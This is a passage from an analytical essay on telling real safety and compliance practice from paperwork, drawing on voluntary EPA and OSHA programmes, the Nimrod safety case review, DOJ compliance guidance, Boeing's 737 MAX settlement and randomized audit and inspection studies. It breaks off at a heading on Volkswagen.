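A facility-specific deal can use a firm's knowledge of its own plant better than any general rule, but both sides have to agree on the baseline for measuring improvement. Suppose, for example, that a plant's permits allow it to emit 100 tonnes a year and it actually emits 60. If the plant promises to emit no more than 80, it has accepted a stricter limit but can still increase its pollution by a third. An outsider who reads that the plant has agreed to a 20% cut would have no reason to suspect that its emissions could rise. The adoption gap here comes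 from the choice of baseline, so a regulator could keep perfect records of the firm's compliance and never notice it.

### Safety stars that kept their status

The EPA had modelled Performance Track on the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started in 1982. VPP members are exempt from routine inspections, but OSHA can still inspect them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

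The entry test is much stronger than a review of documents. According to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, a site must have had a full safety management system for at least a year. The system must include committed managers, workers who help run it, hazard analysis and control, and training. OSHA must not have cited the site for a wilful violation in the previous three years, and the site's injury and illness rates must compare favourably with its industry's average. Three to five reviewers then spend about four days at the site, checking the injury figures, interviewing workers and managers, and walking through the site. Trained volunteers from other member companies do some of this work.

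Injury rates are a useful check on the paperwork, but chance affects them heavily at small sites. In an industry with four injuries per 100 workers a year, a typical site with 20 workers would average 2.4 injuries over three years, and a site 50% more dangerous would average 3.6. If injuries occur independently, the more dangerous site would still have about a 30% chance of recording two or fewer, which is below the industry average. The share of VPP sites with fewer than 100 workers rose from 28% to 39% between 2003 and 2008.

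After admission the checks were less thorough. Sites in the top category, Star, which included almost all members, were reviewed on site again only every three to five years. In between, OSHA relied on the injury rates that sites reported each year. GAO found discrepancies between those rates and the ones OSHA's reviewers noted on their visits. A site that could lose its status if its rate rose had some reason to record fewer injuries, but GAO did not establish that this explained the discrepancies.

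GAO also reviewed the VPP files of 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. After a death, OSHA's regional offices were supposed to review the site's safety system and decide whether the site should stay in the programme. None of the 30 files recorded any action by the regional VPP staff. GAO learned from separate inspection records and interviews with officials that some sites had safety violations related to the deaths, and that one had seven serious violations. Some sites remained in the programme although they no longer met its definition of an exemplary workplace.

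Even a well-run dangerous workplace can have a fatal accident, and most members had at least 100 workers, so a death at a member site does not prove that its safety system was cosmetic. Someone may also have followed up on a death even if the file is empty. But if a death and related violations don't reliably lead to a documented decision about membership, the "Star" label is weak evidence of a site's current safety.

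OSHA's emphasis on growth may have contributed. The number of sites more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, and in each region the manager who recruited new members also arranged their reviews. A manager with both jobs has to weigh expelling a member against growing the programme. OSHA also could not say what it would lose by expelling sites, because it had set no goals for the programme and had not measured its effect on injuries. The one study it commissioned had a flawed design and too few responses to be reliable.

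OSHA largely accepted GAO's recommendations. The U.S. Department of Labor announced an evaluation of the programme, and Barab (2009), in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, instructed regional offices to tighten their procedures. Unlike Performance Track, the programme survived, and it had more than 2,300 federal and state sites by October 2013.

### When factories promised to police themselves

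Regulators struggled to choose and monitor good firms in Performance Track and the VPP, but neither programme offers a clean test of whether a firm's promise changes its behaviour. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked for one in a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves under the EPA's Audit Policy.

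That policy dates from 1995. A facility that discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, although the EPA may still recover any profit from the violation. The facility also commits to preventing the problem from recurring. Short and Toffel treated these commitments as initially symbolic, because a facility can make one without changing how it works. They measured whether compliance practices and outcomes later improved, and under what conditions.

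Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through when they had committed without an explicit threat. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

Close surveillance and explicit threats can affect managers differently. When inspections cover a whole industry, managers can see that violations will probably come to light, and they are reassured that competitors are not saving money by cheating. A threat aimed at one facility gives its managers a reason to promise whatever will make the threat go away. Short and Toffel argue that such a threat can also undermine managers' own sense that they ought to obey the law, which self-policing depends on once the inspector has left.

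The surveillance results are unlikely to be an artifact of the records, because closer inspection usually uncovers more violations and so would tend to make watched facilities look worse. The effect of threats is less certain, because regulators presumably threatened facilities they already distrusted, and those might have broken their promises anyway. Adjusting for a facility's past violations in a statistical model does not account for suspicions that regulators never recorded.

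In her study of state planning laws, Lori Bennear found that plants cut their toxic releases after the law forced them to plan. This need not contradict the finding on coercion, because the law set the same requirement for every plant in the state, including competitors, rather than threatening a single plant.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that facilities disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned missing reports than emissions. A facility could build a reputation for candour by disclosing minor violations while keeping quiet about its expensive problems.

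*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) is more encouraging. Regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that had reported themselves, and those facilities went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seemed justified. But in Toffel and Short's earlier result, surveillance was one of the conditions under which facilities kept their commitments, which suggests that lighter treatment has a limit. Regulators can probably inspect a facility somewhat less often without harm once it has reported itself and improved. If they stop inspecting altogether, they will not notice when it no longer deserves lighter treatment.

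The evidence supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that cooperation works best with enforcement behind it, but gives less support to starting every firm at the base of the pyramid. Short and Toffel found that firms with bad records, which regulators most want to reform, were the least likely to keep a promise to reform themselves. For those firms, self-policing is a poor substitute for inspections and penalties.

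A regulator can reward good firms with faster permits or public recognition and still inspect them at random. In the earlier model, the firm was willing to spend $300,000 a year on keeping its promises. If the yearly value of its privileges doubled to $100,000 but the chance of discovery fell from 30% to 5%, it would be willing to spend only $72,500. With the chance of discovery at 5%, the privileges would have to be worth about $606,000 a year to bring that figure back to $300,000.

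## How does a safety case turn into paperwork?

A safety case can turn into paperwork without anyone being dishonest. This happens when the people who write it start by assuming that the system is safe and the people who approve it never test that assumption. The EPA and OSHA asked members of their voluntary programmes to show that they managed pollution or safety well in general. A safety case is more demanding because the firm has to argue that one particular system is safe, but the firm can still write that argument without learning anything new about the system.

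### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, a guide for operators of British military aircraft, draws on the work of Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. The top claim in a safety case is normally that the system is safe to operate. The people writing the case divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as test results, calculations or maintenance records. They also give an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. The argument depends on assumptions, including where and how people will use the system.

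The restaurant refrigerator from earlier could have a small safety case. The top claim is that the fish is safe to eat, and one supporting claim is that it stays below 4°C. The evidence is the daily temperature log. The argument is that low readings show the fish is cold, which assumes the thermometer measures the temperature where the fish is kept. If the thermometer is beside the cooling vent, that assumption is false and the case fails. Kelly complains that people who write safety cases often present a lot of evidence without stating the argument. A reader who has only the log would have little reason to ask about the thermometer.

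Regulators ask for safety cases partly for the same reason they ask for management plans, which is that the firm knows its own product better than they do, as Kelly (2011) points out in *Safety Cases*. Detailed rules also tend to be written after accidents and to lag behind new technology. In a safety case, the firm has to show why no serious hazard remains uncontrolled, so the regulator does not have to find the fault. The regulator can then question each step of the reasoning, which it cannot do with an accident rate too low to measure. Britain has required safety cases at nuclear sites since 1965, international standards recommend them for road vehicles and railway electronics, and OpenAI plans to require them for training its AI models.

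### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. The pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode six minutes after the first fire warning (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). All 14 people on board died.

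Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss for the Defence Secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and entered a compartment with a very hot air duct. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The danger came from the design, which engineers had created in three steps: the original duct in about 1969, an extra cooling system in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

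A safety case drawn up between 2001 and 2005 should have caught this. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. They treated the safety case as a record of something they thought they already knew. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, blames the failure on a widespread assumption among them that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

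The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several places where the document did not match the aircraft.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
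| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

At one leak per million hours, 30 leaks would take 30 million flying hours, equivalent to more than 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop for a year. If the figure was meant to apply to each coupling separately, the mismatch is smaller, but the Authority still calls the estimate far too optimistic.

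BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. For many of these hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the others the impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

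QinetiQ's representative came to the critical handover meeting inadequately briefed, and the company later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not read the reports carefully. It also signed off the work, then rated Hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but have the military write them in-house and rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be succinct, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and created the Military Aviation Authority as a result.

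### When the conclusion comes first

The belief that the Nimrod was safe had some basis, but a weak one. By the formula used earlier for AI developers, thirty years without a fire of this kind would still leave a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the fleet's yearly risk. The aircraft's permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so in 2004 only about fifteen years of the record applied to the design that burned. With fifteen years, the bound rises to about 18%.

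Simple probability also shows what an analysis loses when its authors have already decided on the answer. Suppose that 10% of systems of some kind have a fatal flaw. A searching analysis approves 95% of the sound systems and 30% of the flawed ones. Among approved systems, the share with a fatal flaw is then

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 3.4%.

If the authors would approve every system whatever they found, the share of unsafe systems among those approved stays at 10%, however long the document is. A regulator who mistakes this kind of analysis for one that could have led to rejection will think the risk is about a third of its true size.

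In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander call this "probative blindness", meaning safety work that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. By this standard, the Nimrod safety case was worse than having none, because its false statement about a fire suppression system gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire in that compartment.

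A long document makes such errors harder to find. Haddon-Cave complained that trivial hazards got as much attention in safety cases as catastrophic ones, and that contractors padded the documents to justify an invoice or to achieve a "thud factor". Kelly warned in 2008 about safety cases in which a diagram states that the firm has dealt with all identified hazards and cites a hazard log as proof. Readers who don't check the log won't see that some hazards are still marked "Open".

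The people who wrote the safety case also lacked information that others had. Aircrew would have known that the duct stayed hot in flight, and mechanics knew how often the couplings leaked. Yet operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, did not know that the original safety case existed. Haddon-Cave found that the military routinely gave this work to consultants, some of whom may never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about.

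Having three organisations involved in the approval was a strong safeguard only if they checked independently. If each had a 30% chance of missing a given error, three independent checks would all miss it 2.7% of the time. If the second and third organisations relied on the first, the figure would remain 30%. A former railway inspector told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The people who should have checked the Nimrod case were also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a target of cutting the military logistics organisation's output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06.

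The safety case also left out lessons from experience with the aircraft. Previous flights had shown that fuel could escape during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back, but the people who wrote the safety case did not identify the hazard. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call. The finished safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

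BAE Systems deliberately concealed the open hazards, but the other failures could have happened without that concealment. An engineer can sincerely trust a 30-year record, a consultant can describe the aircraft from old drawings, and a busy reviewer can rely on a respected manufacturer. Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and instead blamed structure, culture and procedure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that investigators should generally assume the people running a failing system acted in good faith. They describe how incentives can lead people to keep doing risk management after it has stopped reducing risk.

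### Does the task itself create the bias?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has investigated many major accidents, thinks the method invites these failures. Someone who has to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, at a time when many people were recommending safety cases for American drilling. In response, she wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) to argue against adopting them. In a message to an email list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

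Leveson would have the regulator prescribe a process of analysis. She argues that a firm following a set process doesn't choose which information to show the regulator and isn't free to ignore unfavourable results. This would remove some opportunities for bias, but engineers would still have to decide which hazards are credible. HACCP prescribes such a process, yet most of the meat plants that the USDA reviewed in depth had incomplete hazard analyses.

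Other engineers on the list doubted that the bias was specific to safety cases. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, engineers who help certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from it. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor who knew assessors in both systems saw no systematic difference in how the assessors worked, and said that some companies presented the same case for the same equipment to both. These are the impressions of experienced people, but an assessor who shares an author's bias would find it hard to notice. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, takes Leveson's side, citing research as evidence that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

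Leveson and Haddon-Cave draw different lessons from the loss of a Nimrod aircraft. In MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson uses the accident to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. She says the accident report identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave also condemned "paper safety", but concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have prevented the loss. His proposed Risk Case partly meets her objection, because preparing it involves asking what could make the aircraft unsafe.

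### What the North Sea record can show

The strongest practical argument for safety cases comes from the British offshore oil industry. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator prepare a safety case, and regulations made this a requirement in 1992. He thought the people who would suffer from a failure should organise safety themselves. The operator was to use the safety case mainly to show itself that its activities were safe, and to keep discussing it with the regulator rather than treat it as a one-off exercise.

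No UK platform has since had a disaster on that scale. This is only weak evidence that safety cases work, because one disaster gives a poor estimate of how often to expect another. If such disasters happened once every 20 years on average and safety cases made no difference, the chance of seeing none in the 34 years since 1992 would be e^(−34/20), or about 18%. It would take about 60 years without such a disaster to bring that chance down to 5%.

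The Deepwater Horizon commission reported in 2011 that, between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Regulation may explain part of this difference. But "European waters" included countries with different rules from Britain's, and the figures covered ordinary workplace deaths as well as the major accidents that a safety case is mainly meant to prevent.

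Several other things changed in Britain at about the same time. The government required emergency shut-off valves on offshore pipelines in 1989, and in 1991 it moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, a specialist regulator. The companies had also just seen a competitor's platform burn. Every UK installation had to have a safety case, so researchers have no similar British platforms without one to compare with. The detailed national database of offshore oil and gas leaks began only in October 1992, too late to provide a baseline.

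Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) take the claimed benefits and some of the objections seriously, but acknowledge that the effectiveness of safety cases remains largely untested. Even if safety cases were proven to work offshore, they might not work in another industry. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a published criticism that safety cases depend on the regulatory culture around them. The North Sea regulator had specialist staff who could challenge an operator, whereas the Nimrod's project team had outsourced much of its thinking to the companies it was supposed to check.

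### Was the Nimrod simply a bad safety case?

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod shows what happens when people ignore good practice. The facts support them. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case left out the operators, the project team broke its own safety management plan, and QinetiQ signed off in breach of the relevant regulations. Habli and colleagues also argue that some general criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that firms always finish the design before writing a safety case. But they consider confirmation bias a credible concern. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which tries to improve the method, acknowledges that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's.

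If a defender says that every safety case that failed was a bad one, no accident could disprove the claim, because an investigator can nearly always find a departure from good practice afterward. To test the claim, somebody has to judge the quality of a safety case before knowing how the system performed.

Researchers could test the defenders' reply on old safety cases. Assessors who did not know a system's later history would score its case against fixed criteria, such as whether operators contributed and whether its authors had resolved every serious hazard. Researchers would then count the serious hazards that each case had missed and that emerged in service. Near misses and design faults are common enough to count, unlike catastrophes. If the high-scoring cases had missed as many hazards as the low-scoring ones, that would weaken the reply.

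An experiment could test Leveson's objection more directly. Researchers would plant hazards in a realistic design, such as a hot duct near a place where fuel can collect. Some teams would write a safety case according to good practice, while others would follow a prescribed hazard analysis without arguing that the design is safe. If one method found 80% of the planted hazards and the other 60%, the researchers would need about 80 hazards per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Eight teams per method with ten hazards each would provide that many, though a real study would need more teams because mistakes within a team are related.

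Researchers have seldom run tests of this kind, even on techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of the techniques usually offer an example that gives a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

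A regulator also needs to know how often firms achieve good practice. Suppose a good safety case catches 90% of fatal hazards and a poor one catches 10%. If only one in five is good, the regime catches 26% overall. The Military Aviation Authority has reported that, despite good intentions, military safety cases were "all too often" just stores of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the claim of safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of common problems with safety cases, along with the shortcomings found in the Nimrod review. Neither regulator's guidance measures how common these faults are, but both suggest that they extend well beyond the Nimrod.

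## How have regulators tried to tell working systems from paper ones?

Regulators have done best when they checked a firm's paperwork against something the firm could not control, such as a repeat measurement by someone else or a visit on a randomly chosen day. Good experimental evidence supports both methods. More often, officials question the firm about its programme, but there is much less evidence that this works. American prosecutors, for example, work from a long list of questions about compliance programmes.

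### Questioning the programme

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors decide whether a firm deserves leniency. Its three groups of questions cover whether the programme is well designed, whether the firm applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors consider the programme as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges, so a firm can earn credit for improving it after the offence.

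Questions about a compliance system's design can reveal an adoption gap. To find a practice gap, prosecutors may ask more searching questions, such as whether the firm ever stopped or changed a deal because its compliance staff objected, and why it refused the staff's requests for money. They may also ask whether anyone has tracked a hotline report from start to finish, or how much pay the firm has taken back from executives who broke the rules.

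The guidance is weakest on how to tell whether a programme actually prevents misconduct. Like the Sentencing Guidelines, it does not treat misconduct alone as proof of a bad programme, and it describes judging whether a programme worked at the time of the offence as one of the hardest tasks prosecutors face. If the programme itself discovered the misconduct, the guidance treats that as strong evidence in its favour. Prosecutors can also check whether the programme has caught other violations and whether the company has honestly analysed what caused this one.

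The department hired its first compliance expert, Hui Chen, in 2015 and published the questions in 2017. Soltes recounts that many companies and law firms treated them as a handbook and believed that a firm had an effective programme if it could answer each one adequately. The department had stated in the document that it was neither a checklist nor a formula, and gave no model answers. Soltes defends that choice, arguing that firms might game any specific measure it published.

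The latest full revision dates from September 2024. *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, a speech announcing the revision, describes three main additions. Prosecutors now ask how a firm manages the risks of new technology such as AI, whether it encourages employees to report misconduct, and whether its compliance staff can get the data they need. They also compare the technology a firm uses for compliance with the technology it uses to make money.

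That version was still in use in 2026, according to Forensic Risk Alliance, a consultancy, but in March of that year the department changed the rewards for firms by adopting a single policy for almost all corporate crime. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) explains that a firm that reports itself, cooperates fully and puts matters right will normally escape prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances. A firm that narrowly misses those conditions may get 50% to 75% off the lowest fine in the guideline range. Putting matters right includes having an effective compliance programme, so prosecutors still have to judge whether a firm's programme is effective.

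In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance on compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. One of the officials responsible urged companies to limit what AI agents are authorised to do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department expects rigorous internal controls but wrote that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

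### What counts as a good answer?

A firm can defeat this kind of questioning with figures that prove very little. In one survey that Soltes cites, half of the firms judged their training by the share of employees who completed it. He compares this to judging a teacher by how many students hand in the exam. An employee's signature confirming that they have read a policy is similarly weak evidence, because they may have signed without reading it, though the signature may help the firm dismiss them later.

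Other figures, such as the number of people disciplined, are relevant but incomplete. A firm that disciplined nine people last year looks strict if it had nine violations, but much less strict if it had fifty and the nine were its most junior and least profitable employees.

Public statements by executives are hard to assess before something tests them. Goldman Sachs had long published principles about integrity and obeying the spirit of the law. When a shareholder sued in 2010, claiming these statements were misleading, the bank called most of them "puffery" or opinion. Soltes takes this as an admission that the bank was never really committed to them. That may go too far, since lawyers also use "puffery" for statements too vague to sue over. Either way, a prosecutor should not give a firm much credit for such statements.

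Hotline figures are as ambiguous as counts of violations. Argentieri mentioned a company that began to consider compliance in its annual reviews and then received more reports of possible problems. She offered this as an early sign that the department's pay policy was changing behaviour. That is plausible, but reports could also have risen because misconduct increased.

Soltes proposes testing whether each part of a programme achieves its purpose. A firm would assess training by quizzing employees before the course and again weeks or months later, with questions drawn at random from the same bank. It would then check whether trained employees committed fewer violations than similar untrained ones. It would assess discipline with a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to see whether senior or high-earning employees got lighter punishments for the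 same offence.

His test for a hotline is whether calls rise when alleged misconduct rises, after allowing for the number of employees, how easy the hotline is to use and how much employees used it before. But a firm may learn of most allegations through the hotline itself. It could avoid this problem by submitting invented reports and checking what happens to them, although that would show only how it handles reports, not whether real witnesses dare to make them.

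Soltes also describes how two investment banks tested the behaviour of new analysts. The banks gave them an exam, forbade them to look up answers online and told them that anyone who failed could retake it. More than twenty analysts looked up answers anyway, on company computers, and lost their jobs. The banks learned more from this than they would have by asking the analysts whether they followed rules.

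Such tests could reveal a practice gap and sometimes an outcome gap, but a firm can still manipulate them, for example by saving the easy questions for after the course. Soltes acknowledges that a firm may also seem to have excellent training because it rarely detects violations. He offers his models as designs for firms to use, so they are not yet evidence that prosecutors can tell good programmes from bad ones.

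Small samples also make it hard to tell whether training works. Suppose that 2% of employees commit a recorded violation each year and training halves that rate. A firm would need about 2,300 trained employees and 2,300 untrained ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so most firms could not run this test alone.

### Why does nobody insist on testing?

Firms may have good reasons not to find out whether their programmes work. Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, call this the "compliance trap". A serious test produces evidence that prosecutors, private litigants and journalists can use against the firm, as monitoring does in Arlen and Kraakman's argument. Compliance staff may also worry about their reputations if a test shows that a programme they designed has failed.

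In an invented example, a test costs a firm $200,000 and has a 50% chance of revealing that its compliance programme doesn't work. Repairing the programme would save the firm $3 million in expected penalties, but the record of failure would add $4 million to its expected losses from lawsuits. The test's expected value to the firm is 0.5 × ($3 million − $4million) − $200,000, or −$700,000. If nobody could use the record in court, it would be $1.3 million.

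The authorities could demand tests, but Garrett and Mitchell argue that they rarely do, even in settlements. Prosecutors can announce that they have imposed a tough programme, but a test might show that it was a waste of money. Also, many regulators and compliance officers are lawyers or industry insiders who aren't trained to design experiments. Garrett and Mitchell found that almost all Fortune 100 companies disclosed extensive compliance structures, but few reported trying to assess their effects systematically. Some may test privately, for the reasons above.

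Garrett and Mitchell propose requiring firms to report what they have done to test their programmes, while protecting the test data and barring litigants from using the required reports. Campaigners and lawyers for victims fear that firms would use this protection to hide wrongdoing. A firm could indeed discover a failing programme, leave it alone and keep the evidence secret. A report on its testing would not necessarily expose this, so a regulator would also need to learn whether the firm had acted on the results. Garrett and Mitchell also propose that similar firms coordinate their testing, which would help with the problem of small numbers.

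### Boeing's three years of promised improvement

Boeing's settlement over the 737 MAX shows how long prosecutors can go without knowing whether a promised compliance programme works. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the US aviation regulator because two Boeing technical pilots had misled officials about flight-control software that contributed to both crashes.

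In January 2021 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met conditions that included paying more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and strengthening its compliance programme. The department had Boeing report on its own progress rather than requiring an independent monitor. It reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it and that Boeing had already improved its programme.

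On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing replied that it had honoured the terms.

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept a monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the Justice Department planned to select the monitor. In 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute. Boeing committed about $1.1 billion, including a further fine, money for the victims' families and investment in safety and compliance. It also agreed to hire an independent compliance consultant in place of a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he wrote that the agreement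 did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

The breach finding doesn't prove that Boeing's programme was cosmetic. Boeing disputed the finding, which was never tested at trial, and the missing bolts behind the panel accident were a manufacturing failure that an anti-fraud programme might not have caught. But the department had received Boeing's reports for three years and announced a breach only after an accident drew attention to the company. We also can't tell from this case whether a monitor would have found the problems earlier.

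### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

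They divided 473 plants at random. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could not withhold payment.
- Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings at the same plants soon afterwards.
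- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

In the control group, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. At least 56% of the plants with a clean report (52 of every 93) were therefore over the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they chose a number that would pass instead of measuring.

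Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and were more truthful at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

In response, the plants cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. A standard deviation here measures how much plants typically differ from each other. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

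A calculation, not from the study, shows why the changes might reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor gains g from a false report, and a repeat measurement exposes it with probability b, costing the auditor L in lost work. The auditor has no financial reason to lie if g ≤ bL. If keeping a client is worth $500 and exposure costs $2,000, the regulator has to recheck at least 25% of readings. If auditors are assigned at random, so that clients can't rehire them and the only gain from lying is a $100 bribe, rechecking 5% is enough.

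The researchers introduced the changes together, so the main comparison cannot show how much each contributed. A plant could still defeat the new system by bribing whichever auditor arrived, or by switching on its filters only when it expected a visit. The fall in pollution suggests that such tactics did not cancel the benefit.

The result may not extend to every kind of audit. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with the first engineer's, but two auditors who read the same safety case may share a mistaken assumption, and paying them differently will not correct it. This may help explain why third-party certification of Responsible Care had no discernible effect on emissions, though another possible reason is that those auditors worked for the companies they checked.

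### Arriving on a random day

An inspector who visits a workplace can check directly whether practice matches the paperwork. It is harder to learn whether inspections reduce harm, because inspectors often go where an accident or complaint has already occurred. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency had assigned at random within hazardous industries. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not selected.

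Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the others, and injury costs fell 26%. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

The figures came from workers' compensation claims, so a firm could have improved its record by discouraging claims. But employees with minor injuries are probably the easiest to discourage, and losing only minor claims would raise the average cost per claim. The estimates imply that this average fell by about 18% (0.74 ÷ 0.906 ≈ 0.82). Because the cost estimate is imprecise, this casts doubt on that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

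A later study by the same three economists, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), examined a federal programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented about 9% of serious injuries over the next five years. The economists estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most.

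Random selection can help show whether inspections work, but it may not be the best way to choose every visit. In Gujarat, Duflo and her colleagues separately doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the extra visits to be random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimated that the visits officials chose themselves reduced pollution three times as much as random ones would have, because officials had a fair idea of which plants were worst. A regulator may therefore want to target most of its visits and keep some random, so that no firm can be sure of avoiding inspection.

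A firm can also defeat an unannounced inspection by warning its staff when inspectors arrive. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators found that guards at the gate had alerted people underground when inspectors arrived, which gave them time to correct or hide hazards. The company also kept two sets of books, and recorded hazards in its internal set that it left out of the one inspectors saw.

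### How Volkswagen passed the test
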